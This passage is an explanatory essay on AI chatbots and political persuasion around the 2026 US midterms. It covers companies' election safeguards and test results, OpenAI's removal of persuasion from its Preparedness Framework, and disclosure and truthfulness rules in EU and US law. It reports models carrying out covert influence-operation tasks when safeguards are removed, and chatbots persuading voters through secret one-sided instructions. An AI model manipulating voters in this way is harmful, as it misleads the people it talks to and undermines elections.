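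Other companies set different limits, so a campaign that one company turns away can often go to another. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a ban on deceptive campaigns, but the company's tests treat creating campaign content as a legitimate request. Bernard's *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (June 2026) noted that the search company Perplexity prohibited use for political campaigns, while xAI, which makes Grok, had no clear election policy.

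Anthropic tested its models before the midterms with 300 harmful requests about elections and 300 legitimate ones. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all of them, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8 per cent. In longer simulated conversations that imitated covert influence operations, they responded appropriately 94 and 90 per cent of the time, respectively. Someone who keeps trying is more likely to succeed. If each attempt had an independent 6 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 46 per cent. Anthropic also monitors accounts, which should catch some persistent users.

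Anthropic tested for the first time whether its models could run an influence campaign from start to finish without human prompting. With safeguards in place, the latest models refused nearly every task. Without them, only Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half of the tasks, and the company judged that they would still need substantial human direction.

Anthropic also prepared for voters' questions. Claude searched the web for 92 to 95 per cent of test questions about the midterms, and a banner on its website directed people to the nonprofit voting guide TurboVote. But searching doesn't guarantee a correct answer, and Claude had a high error rate on voting questions in the October audit.

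Models rarely refuse to argue about ordinary political issues. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* reports that in the August 2025 experiment on immigration and the minimum wage, models from four companies agreed to persuade in every conversation. In November, the only refusal came from Claude, which discussed both sides instead. Complying isn't necessarily a failure, because arguing for a higher minimum wage is legitimate and a model can't easily tell a researcher from a campaign. But it means bans on campaigning depend on companies spotting suspicious accounts.

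Companies can't monitor accounts when people run open models on their own computers, and a reward model can make even a small language model persuasive. A developer's rules may therefore stop campaigns that fear bad publicity but do little about anonymous propagandists.

### OpenAI's decision on persuasion

OpenAI used to assess persuasion as one of the main dangers of a new model before release. In April 2025 it removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, the document that governs how it handles severe risks. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company will instead address persuasion through its guidelines for model behaviour, its restrictions on political campaigning and its investigations of misuse.

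OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) now tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports reactions to OpenAI's decision to handle persuasion through its terms of service. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights manipulated media, called the change a mistake "given the increasing persuasive power of LLMs". Courtney Radsch, a policy researcher, said it ignored the danger to children, people who know little about AI and those living under authoritarian governments. A safety researcher who asked for anonymity thought it reasonable, because the risk is hard to evaluate before release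 and less clear-cut than help with a chemical weapon. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI had left persuasion off even its secondary list of dangers to research.

The argument about measurement is weak, because researchers have measured the persuasiveness of dozens of models in controlled experiments. The argument about severity is stronger, but only because of OpenAI's definition. The decision makes sense under that definition, which leaves out most of what people fear from political persuasion. For example, a country can't easily undo a stolen election, even one that kills nobody and has no obvious price.

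Other companies and later rules have moved the opposite way. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced that Google DeepMind would treat harmful manipulation as a critical capability. OpenAI itself now lists harmful manipulation, including election interference, in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with European and Californian rules. But the framework calls OpenAI's approach "exploratory" and prefers monitoring after release to testing before it, although monitoring can reveal how people misuse a model only after some have begun to do so.

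### What the law covers

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to make sure that people know when they are dealing with a chatbot. This kind of disclosure made no difference to persuasion in the British experiment, though it may help people in other ways.

A separate EU regulation requires more disclosure from political advertisers. They must label political advertisements, name the sponsor and, if they use personal data to choose their audience, explain the main criteria. The regulation doesn't govern AI chatbots, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest extending its logic to them, so that people would learn what a chatbot is meant to achieve.

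The United States has no general federal equivalent. Two labelling bills introduced in Congress in 2023 did not pass, according to Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness*. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) supports another bill, which would prohibit people from knowingly distributing materially deceptive AI content about federal candidates. That bill would presumably still allow a chatbot that gives accurate but one-sided information.

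By 2025 more than half of US states had laws on AI in campaigns, but most of these laws cover realistic fake images, audio or video of candidates, not typed conversations. California's bot law, which took effect in 2019, is more relevant because it forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to influence their vote. But it was written for websites, apps and social networks, so it is doubtful that it covers text messages, and it allows bots that disclose they are bots.

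Federal telephone rules concern how campaigns contact people more than what they say. In January 2024, calls using a fake Joe Biden voice urged New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in their primary. The next month, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial under a 1991 law, so callers generally need consent before using them to ring mobile phones. For texts, the law restricts automatic dialling equipment, which the Supreme Court limited in 2021 to equipment that uses a random or sequential number generator. Texting a list of registered voters usually doesn't involve such equipment. These rules don't require an AI that answers a voter's reply to be accurate or to reveal its instructions.

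### A duty to tell the truth

In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (2024), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell, who study technology and law at Oxford, proposed a more direct remedy, a legal duty for companies that provide language models to bring them closer to the truth through open, democratic processes. They call the subtle errors in confident AI answers "careless speech" and argue that these could gradually degrade shared knowledge. Existing European law contains only limited duties to tell the truth, which apply to particular sectors.

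The duty would fall on the party best able to reduce errors, and it suits questions with clear answers, such as when voter registration closes. It would do less about persuasion, because a chatbot can persuade and mislead people using only true claims. The duty would matter most when one side has little evidence, as with conspiracy theories.

The main objection is that somebody must decide what is true, which was also a problem in the fact-checks of the American election chatbots. A government with that power could use it to punish its critics. A company afraid of lawsuits might also stop its chatbot from discussing politics at all, and voters would then lose its accurate answers as well as its false ones.

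American courts have been hostile to laws against political falsehoods. In 2012, the Supreme Court struck down a ban on lying about military medals, and in 2016 a federal appeals court struck down Ohio's ban on false campaign statements. In August 2025, a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive AI content about elections. Courts have been more willing to uphold disclosure rules. In *Citizens United* (2010), the Supreme Court removed limits on companies' political spending but upheld rules that make advertisers identify themselves. A rule forcing a campaign to publish its chatbot's instructions would go further, and a court might object to it.

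Disclosing a chatbot's purpose has better experimental support as a way to reduce persuasion than requiring the chatbot to be truthful. An auditor could check the disclosure by comparing it with the chatbot's written instructions. But disclosure makes people resist good arguments as well as bad ones. A truthfulness requirement would not have this effect, but an auditor would have to judge thousands of separate claims to check compliance.

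Secret instructions are harder to police, because a company could leave them out of its disclosure. But Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot says, so outsiders could look for it without seeing the instructions. They could repeatedly ask the chatbot the same political questions and check whether its answers favour one side.
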